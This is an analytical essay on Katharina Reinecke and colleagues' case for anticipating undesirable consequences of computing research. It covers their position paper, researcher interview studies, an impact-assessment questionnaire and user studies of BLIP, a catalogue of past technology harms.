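# Katharina Reinecke on anticipating the undesirable consequences of computing and AI research

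## What Reinecke and her colleagues argue

Katharina Reinecke is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who studies, among other things, how people's relationship to technology differs across languages, cultures and abilities. In a short position paper, *The Case for Anticipating Undesirable Consequences of Computing Innovations* (Pang et al., 2023), she and three colleagues argue that researchers in every branch of computer science should look for the harm their work may do to society, from the start of a project and throughout it. Her co-authors are Rock Yuren Pang, then a doctoral student, who builds tools to help researchers think about the social effects of their work; Dan Grossman, who often teaches the undergraduate seminar on computer ethics; and Tadayoshi Kohno, who works on computer security and privacy.

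The Allen School, the authors' own department, gives two examples of the undesirable consequences they have in mind in *We come in PEACE*, its article about the paper. In 2020 researchers released Face Depixelizer, a tool that turned a low-resolution picture of a face into a sharp one. Its model made up the missing detail instead of recovering it, and the faces it produced were mostly white, even when the original picture showed someone of another race. A year later web developers and accessibility experts signed an open letter against accessibility overlays, automated tools that vendors market to website owners as a way to improve the user's experience and avoid lawsuits. An overlay could make a site unusable for people with screen readers.

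### Undesirable, unintended and unanticipated consequences

Presumably nobody meant to cause these harms, but people may have been able to foresee them. The usual vocabulary doesn't clearly separate harms that nobody intended from harms that nobody could have foreseen.

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 of "unanticipated consequences", effects of an action, good or bad, that nobody foresaw. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer is an example. A division of General Motors invented these refrigerants around 1930, and their great advantage was that they were inert and did not burn. Scientists did not link them to the destruction of the ozone layer until 1974, as Andrews recounts in *Better anticipating unintended consequences* (2024).

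An unintended consequence is one that the maker did not aim for but may well have foreseen. Andrews gives the example of a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the patient to be drowsy but expects it, and advises against driving.

Reinecke's group came to prefer the term "undesirable consequences" for negative effects on society, whether or not anyone intended or foresaw them. If a city's traffic sensors allow the authorities to track residents, the loss of privacy is undesirable whether the planners overlooked it, accepted it or wanted it.

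Parvin and Pollock (2020) also discuss smart-city traffic control in *Unintended by Design*, through a conversation they put together from several of their own. An enthusiast hopes to clear the road for ambulances. A feminist scholar raises mass surveillance, the danger of hackers attacking a centralised system, and the long wait that patients will still face at the hospital. He ends the discussion by answering that there are always unintended consequences, even though she has just foreseen all of these. Parvin and Pollock object that people say "unintended" as if it meant "unforeseen". This obscures effects that the makers knew about and accepted, so nobody has to explain why the makers went ahead. They draw on the policy analyst Frank de Zwart, who pointed out that policymakers, too, often adopt measures they know may do harm.

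Reinecke's group knew of this objection and at first kept the word "unintended". Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, the interview study on which the position paper draws, quote Parvin and Pollock and then define "unintended" broadly enough to include effects that researchers could have foreseen. The position paper, published later the same year, has "undesirable" in its title. Pang, Santy and colleagues (2024) explain in *BLIP*, a paper on a web tool that catalogues past harms, that they chose "undesirable" to stress that adverse effects were their main concern. That reason has little to do with accountability, but the change still meets part of the objection, because people can't excuse a harm as unintended when the definition ignores intention. In 2024, a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, a group that promotes debate about research directions in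 computing, took up the separate question of who should answer for a harm. According to Griffin (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Deleterious Impacts of Technology*, one of the task force's two essays deals with responsibility for harms that technologists should have foreseen.

### The four proposals

In the position paper, Reinecke and her colleagues mainly object to when researchers think about harm. Researchers tend to do so when a conference asks for an impact statement (a passage on the work's possible effects on society) or after a finished project has raised concern. By then it is too late to change the design.

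Pang and colleagues first propose that all subfields of computer science take part in anticipating undesirable consequences. Recent efforts have concentrated on AI, and they worry that this lets other researchers treat ethics as "someone else's problem". They point to trouble in other fields: the manipulation of users' perception in virtual reality, a privacy dispute at Carnegie Mellon University over sensors in a smart building, touchless haptics (devices that create a sense of touch without contact), and attacks that exploit the accessibility features of operating systems. These examples vary in weight, since the sensor dispute actually happened, while the haptics paper is a "prospective design exploration", according to its title, and the accessibility paper is about what an attacker could do. Together they still show that the potential for harm is not limited to AI. The claim that attention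 to AI makes other researchers complacent is a conjecture. Some people in the 20 interviews did pass responsibility to others, but without a comparison group the study cannot show that talk about AI makes this worse.

They also want the exercise to begin when a team formulates its research problem, because people become invested in an idea once they have worked on it, and because changing a finished system takes much more time than changing a plan. Both reasons are plausible, but the authors cite no data for either. The researchers whom Do and colleagues interviewed favoured thinking about consequences throughout a project, starting when the problem is defined, but their opinion about good practice doesn't show that early reflection changes what teams build.

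The argument for repeating the exercise is also not backed by data. Research changes direction, so a list of risks written in the first month may not fit the system that exists two years later. Pang and colleagues add that researchers will not return to the question regularly unless their institutions give them incentives and teach them to do it efficiently.

The proposal to involve every member of a team is the best supported. Existing procedures put the burden on one person, usually whoever submits the paper or leads the grant proposal. In the interviews, some faculty members said they relied on their students, who had taken ethics courses, while students relied on their advisers' experience, so each group had a reason to leave the matter to the other.

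This supports the account of the problem better than the proposed solution. If everyone has a part in the task, nobody may be in charge of it, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands". *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) attributes this to knowledge being scattered, so that no single person knows enough to act. If that is right, involving the whole team is sensible, but only if the members pool what they know, because five people who each fill in a form alone would be little better off than one.

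Kohno likens the whole approach to computer security. For years he and his colleagues have urged people who build new technologies to adopt a security and privacy mindset from the start, rather than repair vulnerabilities after the damage. He now asks for a "societal mindset" too. The comparison supports acting early to avoid later repairs, but it is a weaker guide to method. A security analyst typically asks how an attacker could make a system do something its designers meant to prevent, whereas many social harms come from systems that do just what their designers wanted. Traffic sensors that track cars accurately, for example, are working properly. There is no specification to check the result against, and people may disagree about whether it is a harm.

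Reinecke and her colleagues don't want to stop risky research. "We aren't saying 'don't do this risky piece of research'", Reinecke told the Allen School; the aim is to anticipate how the risks might arise and to reduce them. The position paper lists responses ranging from disclaimers and regulation to new research questions, but doesn't include dropping a project. The PEACE Project, the department's attempt to put the paper into practice, relies more on encouragement than compulsion. This makes the proposals easy to accept, but it leaves open what a team should do when it finds a serious risk and no remedy.

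### The Collingridge dilemma

The call for an early start faces a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, named the dilemma of control in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

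His example, retold by Croy (1996) in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, was the car. In 1908 anyone could have changed the design and use of cars quite easily, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today the harm is obvious, but change is hard because so much else depends on the car. Croy restates the dilemma as a formal argument. Society can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early or by reacting as they unfold. Control fails either way, because predictions are unreliable and the technology has become too rigid to change by the time society reacts.

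The position paper does not discuss the dilemma. Starting early preserves the freedom to change course but does not by itself supply the missing knowledge. Repetition helps more, because a team that returns to the question after a pilot study knows more than it did at the outset and has not yet released anything. The benefit depends on learning something new in between, since a team that merely thinks again is likely to repeat its first guess. Andrews therefore recommends small trials that look for side effects. Drug companies test in stages, on animals, then on a few volunteers, then on many, whereas social media platforms run local trials only to confirm that a product works technically. Repetition within a project is also limited because many effects appear only after other people have taken up the results, when the project is over and the team has little say.

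Collingridge thought that people decide about new technologies in ignorance, and he advised them to prefer options whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. His advice suggests two questions that Pang and colleagues do not ask: how soon would a research team notice a harm, and could it withdraw what it had released? Publicly released code, for instance, is very hard to recall. Genus and Stirling stress that he also wanted scrutiny to go on long after a technology was established, with opposed interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto". Repeated consideration also involves continuing scrutiny, but it gives outsiders no veto and leaves the team to judge its own work.

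Croy doubts that anyone can do without prediction. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and in 1908 nobody could have worked out how much to spend on monitoring the air. He also thinks complete ignorance is rare, since forecasters in 1990 could say much more about the electric car than their predecessors could about the car of 1908.

How much foresight is possible depends on the kind of harm. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson finds that societies have coped fairly well when a new technology does damage through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant. They have done worse when the damage depends on how people choose to use a versatile capability, and he mentions smartphones and social media. Computing research produces both kinds of harm. Leaks of personal data, tools that serve some racial groups badly and new openings for attackers arise through familiar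 mechanisms, so a team can look for them from the start of a project. But no amount of discussion will establish in advance how millions of people will behave once they have a new capability.

### Foresight or later correction

Some writers conclude that society should rely on correcting mistakes after they happen. The essay *does permissionless innovation even mean anything* (2017), on the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front, argues that innovation is the main source of long-term well-being, that people learn by trial and error, and that policy should respond to evidence of concrete harm, preferably after the fact, rather than to worst-case hypotheticals. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), on the same blog, borrows a warning from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky that people who must know how things will turn out before they act can never act. Marchant and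 Stevens make a more moderate case in a law review article. They would shift much of the effort from prevention to "resilience", which means limiting the damage from a bad outcome, because realistic risks of emerging technologies are so hard to predict.

The history of chlorofluorocarbons partly supports this side, because a review in 1930 could not have found the danger. Scientists did not confirm that the ozone layer existed until 1931. But correction was slow. The treaty that phased out the worst of these chemicals dates from 1987, and a smaller ozone hole persists. Andrews grants that reactive remedies rest on evidence and waste less effort on trivial worries, but he also explains why they come late: courts usually require proof of harm, legislatures wait for public attention, and buyers may ignore harm to others. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the same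 lag for generative AI, where many risks become apparent only after wide deployment.

Much of the case against foresight is an argument against compulsory controls, so it doesn't apply to Reinecke's proposals, under which nobody needs permission to proceed. Wildavsky's warning applies to people who demand certainty, but Pang and colleagues ask only that researchers think about plausible harms and revisit them. The remaining objection is that this takes time, some of which researchers will spend on harms that never happen. Pang and colleagues concede in the position paper that researchers are often short of time, but they don't estimate how much their proposals would take.

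Expanding a technology gradually is a course between predicting its harms and repairing them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models this approach for a technology that may prove good or bad. Going slowly is valuable because it gives people time to learn which it is and to develop remedies, which may be harder to apply at a large scale. This fits well with repeatedly considering a technology's consequences, which requires new information before most of the harm can occur. A research group can release its own prototype in stages, but it seldom decides how fast a company will spread the idea.

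Sometimes, though, companies already know about the harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes for decades after learning from their own research that they caused cancer, and how Meta continued to design features known to be addictive after internal research had found that Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. More reflection would have told these companies nothing new. A voluntary exercise does little to restrain people who foresee a harm and decide to go ahead, so the case for law is much stronger in such cases.

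## Interviews: what researchers say they do

By their own account, university computer scientists seem more often not to have looked for harm than to have known about it and carried on, as tobacco companies and Meta did. The main evidence for this is a 2023 study in which Do and colleagues interviewed 20 of these scientists.

### The 2023 study

The 20 interviewees came from ten North American universities with very high research activity. Half were doctoral students or postdocs and half were professors. Nine worked mainly in AI, the others in fields such as robotics, security, accessibility and virtual reality. Do and colleagues chose them deliberately (purposive sampling). They read researchers' web pages and publications to find people whose applied work had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public, and they aimed for a spread of fields and seniority. All the interviewees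 had built systems and had some industry experience.

The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes and were semi-structured, meaning the interviewers had a list of questions but could follow up on the answers. They asked researchers whether their work had ever had unintended consequences, whether and when they thought about such consequences, what got in the way of doing so, and what would help. The definition of unintended consequences included good ones, but the analysis concentrated on bad ones. For this thematic analysis, members of the team labelled passages in a few transcripts, agreed on a set of labels, applied it to all the interviews and grouped the results into themes.

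All 20 researchers said it was important to consider unintended consequences, and 18 had experienced them in their own work. None looked for them proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time thinking about them, and four said they spent none.

None of the interviewees anticipated undesirable consequences as a regular part of their research, though a few described thinking ahead about possible harms. One doctoral student's adviser had turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses. A professor who works on brain-computer interfaces checked similar papers for problems that other teams had recorded, though those teams had often recorded none. Others had discussed possible harm when someone happened to raise it in a lab meeting.

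More often they reacted, and 13 of the 18 described how an unintended consequence had affected their later decisions. A doctoral student in virtual and augmented reality changed her research topic after people on Reddit commented on a video of her project. Another put a language system online expecting few visitors, and the public sent it over a million adversarial examples, inputs meant to make it misbehave. She spent nights debugging it, answered critics on Twitter and finally issued a disclaimer.

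### Why they did not look ahead

Many interviewees said they did not know how to anticipate the undesirable consequences of their research. One complained that conferences ask for ethics statements but offer no method for thinking about those consequences. A professor of machine learning wanted to know when a project needs an outside expert, and what kind. A doctoral student who expected to release a computer vision demo wanted a policy on how much testing was enough. A new professor of AI and robotics felt responsible, but also "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it".

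The pressure to publish was another obstacle. The machine learning professor admitted tending to keep going for the results rather than stopping to think. A senior roboticist believed that junior professors suffer most, because they don't have "enough oxygen to think about these issues". Two researchers who discovered problems after publication also found it hard to report them, because they could not revise their papers without retracting them or adding a good deal of new work.

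Some researchers trusted their good intentions. A professor whose work on language technology aims to mitigate an existing problem saw no point in worrying about its negative effects. Others thought their work was too obscure to matter. One doctoral student said that anyone who wanted to generate fake news at scale probably wouldn't have used his group's model. Neither argument is reliable. Vendors also promoted accessibility overlays as an improvement, and the researcher whose demo attracted a million hostile inputs had expected little attention too.

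The same doctoral student had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. He reconciled himself to this because it was more or less what the sponsor was paying for. A better way to anticipate consequences would therefore probably have changed little.

Several interviewees relied on their institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that protects people who take part in studies. "The whole point of the IRB is that we're doing things ethically, right?" one of them said. But the Common Rule, the federal regulation that governs these boards, does not allow them to review a project's effects on society. Some of the other interviewees knew this, and one pointed out that many AI projects never come before a board because they involve no participants.

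Students and faculty also left it to each other to anticipate undesirable consequences, even though junior professors in the study doubted their own competence to do so. This sometimes worked, as with the adviser who turned down a risky idea. In another case, a student who had just taken an ethics class pointed out serious issues that the professor had missed.

Finally, many researchers had little access to outside perspectives. A professor of human-computer interaction blamed a lack of diversity in her team for a result that users found "deeply offensive". She later worked with more varied teams and took up participatory design, in which prospective users help shape a technology. The machine learning professor usually had time to ask outsiders for a quick "sanity check", but not to bring them into the project.

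Do and colleagues relate these barriers to the five causes that Merton gave in 1936 for people's failure to foresee the effects of their actions:

- ignorance, or a lack of knowledge and experience;
- error in reasoning or analysis;
- the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people care so much about the immediate result that they ignore any other;
- basic values, when people feel that a fundamental value obliges them to act, and so do not ask what else will follow;
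- self-defeating prophecy, when a prediction itself changes the course of events.

They apply only two of the five causes to their findings. The interviewees' inexperience is a case of ignorance, and the pressure to publish contributes to the immediacy of interest. Error would fit too, since researchers who trust the IRB to consider society are mistaken about what the board does, and it is also a mistake to assume that good aims lead to harmless effects. These causes call for different remedies. A short explanation could correct the mistake about the IRB and good guidance could reduce ignorance, but neither would give junior professors more time.

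### Researchers in industry

Do and colleagues infer that academics would consider consequences more routinely if they expected their work to affect society. Researchers at technology companies offer a partial test of this, because their results can go straight into products. For *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024) held hour-long sessions with 25 such researchers, whose experience covered 12 companies. They too used purposive sampling, and the participants' fields ranged from hardware security to computational biology. In each session, the participant gave an interview and helped to improve a draft questionnaire for assessing a project's impact.

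Participants were more likely to ask what could go wrong when they knew a product would include their work. But they often thought only of existing customers and intended users, and many did not know when or how a product team would use their results. One accessibility researcher said that non-disclosure agreements between teams kept researchers from finding out. Others lost all control over their work once they handed it over. Many concluded that assessing the harm was the product team's job. The academics similarly left the question to an IRB, to policymakers or to one another.

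The company researchers also had reasons to keep quiet that hardly came up in the university interviews. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software worried about misuse, especially by users under 18, but said nothing because his manager was excited about the project and he didn't want to be "a buzz killer". Another said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had discouraged colleagues from raising concerns with managers. Time pressure was a problem in both settings, though in companies it came from product launches as well as publications. By the time one researcher had published a paper on the limitations of some AI models for describing images, the product team had already built those models into new features.

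All but two of the 25 interviewees, including people who specialised in responsible AI, confused the effects of research on society with research integrity or the protection of participants. One interviewee, asked about harm to society, described how the team had protected study participants' privacy, then realised that they had been confusing the two in project meetings. As at the universities, some theorists and people whose work was meant to do good thought they had nothing to assess.

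The comparison only partly supports Do and colleagues' inference. Expecting their work to have a real effect motivates researchers to think about harm, but they may still not know how a product team will use it or have any protection if they object.

### Cards, questionnaires and other remedies

Many of the academics asked for guidelines, yet none reported using existing brainstorming tools. One such tool, *Envisioning Cards*, comes from Reinecke's university. The deck first appeared in 2011 with 32 cards in four suits: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness. The second edition (Friedman, Nathan and colleagues, 2024) has 42 cards and adds a fifth suit for effects over several lifetimes. The deck is part of value sensitive design, an approach in which designers try to identify and respect the values of everyone a technology affects.

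Artefact's *The Tarot Cards of Tech* is a deck of 12 cards for designers and product teams. The questions on the cards include what happens when 100 million people use the product, whom its makers leave out when they picture their users, and what a "bad actor" could do with it.

Do and colleagues think that such tools are often designed for practitioners, do not always suit research, and take a lot of time and effort. The tarot questions, for example, assume a product with users, which someone with a new rendering algorithm may not have. But some researchers may not have heard of the cards, and a better tool could go unused for the same reason.

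Do and colleagues recommend collecting case studies of harm that resulted from computing research. One postdoc had wished for "a resource of common problems", similar to what Reinecke's group later built in BLIP. They also want brainstorming tools that suit researchers and let them build on one another's ideas. They suggest involving people from more varied backgrounds, through participatory design or by inviting the public to comment on ongoing projects. Funders could ask for an analysis of possible harm with each proposal, universities could employ ethics advisers, and researchers could get guidelines on what to do after discovering a harm.

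Conferences could publish audits of research systems and reports on projects that a team changed or cancelled because of their effects on society. Digital libraries could let authors add lessons to papers already published. These incentives use the pressure to publish instead of reducing it, since a researcher who audits a system gets a paper out of it. That is realistic, but it leaves researchers just as busy.

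Deng and colleagues then developed a questionnaire for researchers, the Societal Impact Assessment template. It went through seven versions with the help of the 25 researchers and 16 experts from companies, universities and civil society, and has 16 questions in four parts. Researchers first describe the project, then its intended uses. The third part covers potential impact, including who might be affected, what the best outcome would be, and what harm could come from intended use, accidental misuse or deliberate abuse. Researchers can answer these impact questions in any order, because participants had kept jumping between the people affected and the harms. They are also supposed to return to these questions as the project develops. In the last part, they rank the risks by criteria such as likelihood and magnitude, and plan what to do about them or whom to ask for help.

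Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company tried the template for a week on their own projects. They spent between 25 and 150 minutes on it, with an average of 81. Fourteen thought it could help them draft an impact statement, and 12 said it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should deal with the potential harm of their research. One intern had believed that assistive technology for blind people could have no negative effects, but found some while filling in the template and planned to change the design.

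All 15 participants would recommend the template to others, but eight did not agree that they would use it again. Four thought it was too long, and three were undecided about its length. On a scale of one to five, participants gave it an average of 4.07 for helping them identify negative effects and 3.67 for helping them prepare remedies.

These are the interns' own opinions. Deng and colleagues did not analyse what the interns had written, in order to protect unpublished projects, and the study had no comparison group. Nobody knows, therefore, whether the template helped the interns identify more harms, or more serious ones, than an hour's unaided thought would have. The planned design change is a promising sign, but the study ended too soon to establish whether the intern made it. Deng and colleagues would have preferred to test the template on full-time researchers, but these researchers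 hesitated to commit the time, and some feared that rivals would learn of their ideas. Their reluctance is a bad sign for voluntary use. One of the experts reported that assessments in their organisation improved drastically once researchers heard that managers and executives would read them.

### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are a good way to learn people's reasons. When a paper has no ethics section, readers can't tell whether its authors trusted the IRB, ran out of time or thought the question irrelevant. The published record also leaves out the projects that researchers gave up. For *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025), Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, including Kohno, interviewed 24 security researchers, several of whom had dropped ideas on ethical grounds.

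Most of these researchers said they considered ethics when they designed a project. This seems to contradict the 2023 study, but the two teams asked about different things. The security researchers talked mainly about harm that a study itself might do to participants or running systems, and about how to disclose vulnerabilities. Do and colleagues asked about an innovation's later effects on society.

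People who agree to an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most. Besides interviewing researchers, Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024, and found no discussion of ethics in 839. Many of the 839 were theoretical or proposed system designs, and authors may think about ethics without writing about it. Still, the interviews alone would have made the field seem to discuss ethics in print more often than it does.

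Small samples are also a poor guide to how common a practice is. If 14% of computer scientists routinely looked for possible harms, a random sample of 20 would still include none of them about one time in 20. Do and colleagues did not sample at random, so this calculation does not apply to their result. They note that researchers outside North America, at less research-intensive universities or in more theoretical fields may answer differently.

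They also warn that participants may have sounded more concerned than they were, so the unanimous view that the matter is important is weak evidence of concern. The admissions of neglect are more credible because they are unflattering, although the interviewers made them easier by first explaining that the topic was fairly new to computer science. The recruitment email mentioned finding ways to support researchers, which may have encouraged participants to blame a lack of support.

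Researchers who say they lack guidance may be sincere, but they might not follow it if they had it. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 resubmitted papers in which reviewers for a leading machine learning conference had flagged an ethical concern. In 83% of them, the authors had ignored the concern or changed little more than the wording.

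## User studies: does a catalogue of past harms help?

Reinecke's group has studied whether researchers who say they lack examples of past harm anticipate undesirable consequences better once they have some. The group built BLIP, an online catalogue of such examples, and watched 15 computing researchers use it in two small studies.

In *Anticipating Unintended Consequences of Technology Using Insights from Creativity Support Tools*, a short workshop paper, Pang and Reinecke (2023) treat foreseeing harm as a creative task and propose showing people past incidents to help them do it. The idea comes from creativity research, where experiments had found that people come up with more and better ideas if they see varied examples at the right moment, and that sorting the examples into categories helps. Existing aids mostly consist of questions, which people may not know enough to answer. For instance,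 a question on one of the Envisioning Cards is about the challenges a system will meet in other countries, and a researcher may know nothing about those countries.

Having more ideas is less certain to help in predicting harms than in creative work. A designer can judge a new idea for a chair on the spot, but nobody can tell whether a prediction of harm is good until the technology is in use.

### From magazine article to card

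BLIP draws on four technology magazines: MIT Technology Review, TechCrunch, The Verge and WIRED. One article, from MIT Technology Review, is about digital beauty filters and colorism, which is prejudice against people with darker skin. It begins with Lise, a teenager who had moved from Haiti to Georgia and whose classmates bullied her, most often over her dark complexion.

A classifier first screens articles for the catalogue by title alone. Pang and colleagues trained this small language model on 1,500 titles they had labelled by hand, plus examples from a public database of AI incidents. It discards most product launches and business news with little computation. A title about filters that perpetuate colorism is easy to recognise as relevant.

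BLIP then sends the full text to GPT-3.5, OpenAI's language model, with a prompt to judge whether the article discusses undesirable consequences of social media for society. If the answer is yes, the model summarises the main one in a short paragraph. For the colorism article, the summary was that social media can reinforce colorism and so harm people's mental and physical health, that filters on platforms such as Instagram can lighten skin, and that recommendation algorithms often favour content featuring lighter-skinned people. The summary leaves out Lise's story, but a reader can understand the main point in seconds.

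Next, the model assigns the summary to one of ten aspects of life: economy, environment and sustainability, equality and justice, information and discourse, health and well-being, politics, power, security and privacy, user experience and entertainment, or social norms and relationships. Pang and colleagues adapted this list from the 21 aspects in Artefact's tarot cards. The colorism summary would fit under equality or health, but BLIP allows only one label.

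Finally, the summary appears on a card with a coloured header for its aspect and a link to the original article. Users see the cards in random order unless they filter them by technology or aspect, or search for a word. They can bookmark a card, or remove it if they already know about the harm.

Pang and colleagues tested this process on social media, voice assistants and virtual reality. Their search returned 42,405 articles. The title filter kept 26,628 of them, and the content filter reduced those to 2,616, about 6% of the original results. More than half of these were about social media, and only 278 were about virtual reality.

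One author compared 50 randomly chosen summaries with the articles, and a second confirmed the verdicts. They judged 42 accurate. At that rate, about 400 of the 2,616 summaries would be inaccurate. For example, an article on Google's spoken translation mentioned that the software might mistranslate people with thick accents, a specific fault that engineers could work on, but the summary made a general complaint about people talking to their devices more than to each other.

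The aspect labels were much less accurate, at 38% on 150 articles. Random guessing among ten labels would be right about 10% of the time. Pang and colleagues say the mistakes were rarely egregious, because several labels often fit. Still, a researcher who looks only at the cards for security and privacy will miss any privacy harm that the model labeled as politics.

These results are old. BLIP first ran on GPT-3, and the group reran the process on GPT-3.5 in August 2023, after the first user study. Newer models have long since surpassed both and would probably summarise and sort the articles better. The online bibliography *Rock Yuren Pang*, which covers work up to 2025, lists a 2024 demonstration paper on BLIP but no new evaluation with a later model.

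The catalogue draws on technology magazines, and Pang and colleagues acknowledge that their articles usually address tech-savvy readers. They say the catalogue needs sources in other languages and from outside America to reflect how technology affects different people, which Pang and Reinecke had already called an important challenge in the workshop paper. After participants in the first study asked for academic sources, the group added 20 years of papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. These papers made the catalogue more scholarly but did little to represent the people whom technology magazines overlook.

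### Nine researchers list harms in their field

For the first study, Pang and colleagues recruited three researchers from each of the three fields. All nine had published in their field, and two already worked on ethics-related topics. Each participant first listed from memory all the undesirable consequences they could in that field, then searched the web for more, and finally used BLIP to add any they had not yet mentioned. They had up to 15 minutes for each task but could move on when they ran out of ideas, and nobody used the full time.

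Two authors independently counted the distinct harms. They shuffled the three conditions to avoid favouring their own tool, and counted near-duplicates such as nausea and motion sickness once. The table gives the averages; the rates per minute are the mean number of harms divided by the mean time.

| | Memory | Web search | BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| New harms listed | 6.11 | 3.88 | 7.00 |
| Minutes spent | 7.52 | 8.23 | 10.52 |
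| New harms per minute | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Aspects of life covered | 4.11 | 2.78 | 5.00 |

Participants added more harms with BLIP than by searching the web partly because they spent longer using BLIP. If they had searched for as long at the same pace, they would have found about five harms instead of four, compared with seven using BLIP. They added about 40% more harms per minute with BLIP than with web search. Listing harms from memory was faster than either, since it involves no reading, but participants had already listed all they could.

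Participants could stop whenever they liked, so the extra time they spent with BLIP may count in its favour. One called the interface "addictive". Searching, by contrast, was tedious. One participant found that all the titles on Google looked alike, and another could not tell whether little work existed on the safety of virtual reality or whether the keywords were wrong.

The individual lists show more clearly than the figures for aspects of life that BLIP broadened people's thinking. Longer lists naturally cover more aspects, and participants in all three conditions covered roughly two aspects for every three harms. One researcher, with more than five papers on social media and mental health, listed loneliness, disturbing images and the effect of beautified photos on teenage girls, then searched the web and found more harms to health. With BLIP, this researcher added privacy, the economy,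 bots and freedom of speech.

Pang and colleagues conclude that many researchers fixate on a few issues, and report that only three of the nine covered several aspects from the start. That is hard to reconcile with an average of 4.11 aspects from memory, so fixation may be less common than they suggest.

### Looking harms up and foreseeing them

BLIP always came last, which probably counted against it, because participants had already named the obvious harms and each new one was harder to find. Varying the order would have caused a different problem, because participants who had just read the catalogue could not show what they knew without it. Separate groups would have been better, with one using BLIP and the other searching the web for the same length of time.

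A more serious problem is that participants could copy harms from the cards. Pang and colleagues counted a harm copied from BLIP the same as one that occurred to someone after reading it. People who consult a list of harms will naturally name more of them, but this doesn't show that they have become better at foreseeing harm. Because people can copy from search results too, the study is a fair comparison of two ways to look things up, but a much weaker test of foresight.

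The cards did sometimes prompt people to think for themselves. One participant read a card about people coming to rely on machines for tasks they could do unaided, and was reminded of speaking deliberately so that a voice assistant would understand, a habit that had "fundamentally changed my behaviors". Everyone in the study had at least one such association. Pang and colleagues could have measured this effect by counting these ideas separately, or by asking participants afterwards about a technology the catalogue did not cover.

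A count of harms also doesn't measure how serious they are. Motion sickness in virtual reality counts as much as government censorship that has controversial topics deleted from social media, which one participant had "totally missed" before using BLIP. A team with little time may gain more from learning about one grave harm it had overlooked than about seven minor ones.

The sample was also small, with three people in each field. Pang and colleagues recruited participants through personal connections and institutional Slack channels, so some may have wanted the tool to do well. BLIP seemed to help most with virtual reality and least with social media, perhaps because the press has discussed the harms of social media for years, but with so few participants that is little more than a guess.

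### Six students look for harms relevant to their projects

The first study was about whole fields, but a researcher can know a lot about the harms of social media without seeing how they relate to a new algorithm. Pang and colleagues therefore asked six doctoral students to use BLIP for their current projects, which were in computer vision, vision-language models, mobile technology, computational biology, robotics and ubiquitous computing. The researchers loaded BLIP with material on these subjects beforehand. The students had up to 30 minutes to bookmark everything relevant, and the experimenter left so that they would not feel observed.

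Participants bookmarked an average of 7.67 items in 13.11 minutes. The study did not include a comparison with web search this time, and a bookmark is only a loose sign that someone found a relevant harm. A student building a heart-monitoring system saved an overview of sensors for wearable devices and summaries about wrist devices losing accuracy when people move. These are useful to an engineer, but saving them is closer to a literature search than to foreseeing harm to society. A roboticist bookmarked an article on robots and economic inequality, but also two on possible remedies, one proposing that insurers control self-driving cars.

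One student, whose project adapted a vision-language model to users' preferences, had not considered that this could have undesirable consequences. After reading that overly personalised voice assistants might reduce creativity, the student thought the team should perhaps consider the feature more carefully. Another student later reported to Pang and colleagues having gone back to the bookmarked articles and read them in detail. The researchers did not follow up any of the projects, so nobody knows whether a design changed.

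All six students thought BLIP would be useful to others in their field, but only four found it useful for their own project. Three said they would use it in future projects, and the other three were neutral. In the interviews, the sceptics said that social effects were a side issue in their technical work. The roboticist, who had called their own idea for sharing the income from robots "very naive", did not feel qualified to deal with such problems. The student working on the heart monitor had learned a lot but wasn't sure whose job it was to think about social effects.

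Many academics in the interview study had also passed responsibility to others, and the examples in BLIP did not stop these students from doing the same. Pang and colleagues accept that a tool alone will not change this, and researchers also need incentives and a different culture.

Even participants who were enthusiastic about BLIP did not always plan to use it as its makers hoped. Five of the nine researchers in the first study thought it would give them ideas for an ethics statement or a paper's introduction. A student in the second study wanted it for ethics statements because researchers often can't think of concrete examples. This use would make the statements better informed, but researchers would still start considering consequences late, which Reinecke's position paper objects to. A few participants wanted to use BLIP earlier, to brainstorm about a new topic or choose a research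 question.

### Simulated stakeholders and matched incidents

Researchers can now ask a chatbot what harm their project might do, so web search is no longer the obvious alternative to BLIP. Pang and colleagues decided against letting a language model invent harms, because earlier attempts had produced rather generic ones. A catalogue of real events avoids that problem but can't include unprecedented harms.

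Pang has since studied how computing researchers use simulated dialogues with multiple perspectives to brainstorm societal impacts, in the 2025 conference paper "Synthetic Conversation". Pang's dissertation, *Supporting Societal Impact Ideation through LLM-Powered System Design* (2026), presents two more systems alongside BLIP. PeaceBot combines guiding questions with simulated stakeholders and helps users choose among the resulting ideas. Hippo shows a language model's intermediate reasoning so that users can correct its assumptions before they accept an answer.

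Other groups have recently tested tools of both types. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses only real incidents, 2,034 of them involving AI, and automates the choice of which ones apply to a new product, which BLIP leaves to the user. A language model describes the product and each incident by the same eight features, including the type of technology, field of use and intended users. The system then ranks the incidents by how many features match, weighting some features more than others, and by how similar the descriptions are.

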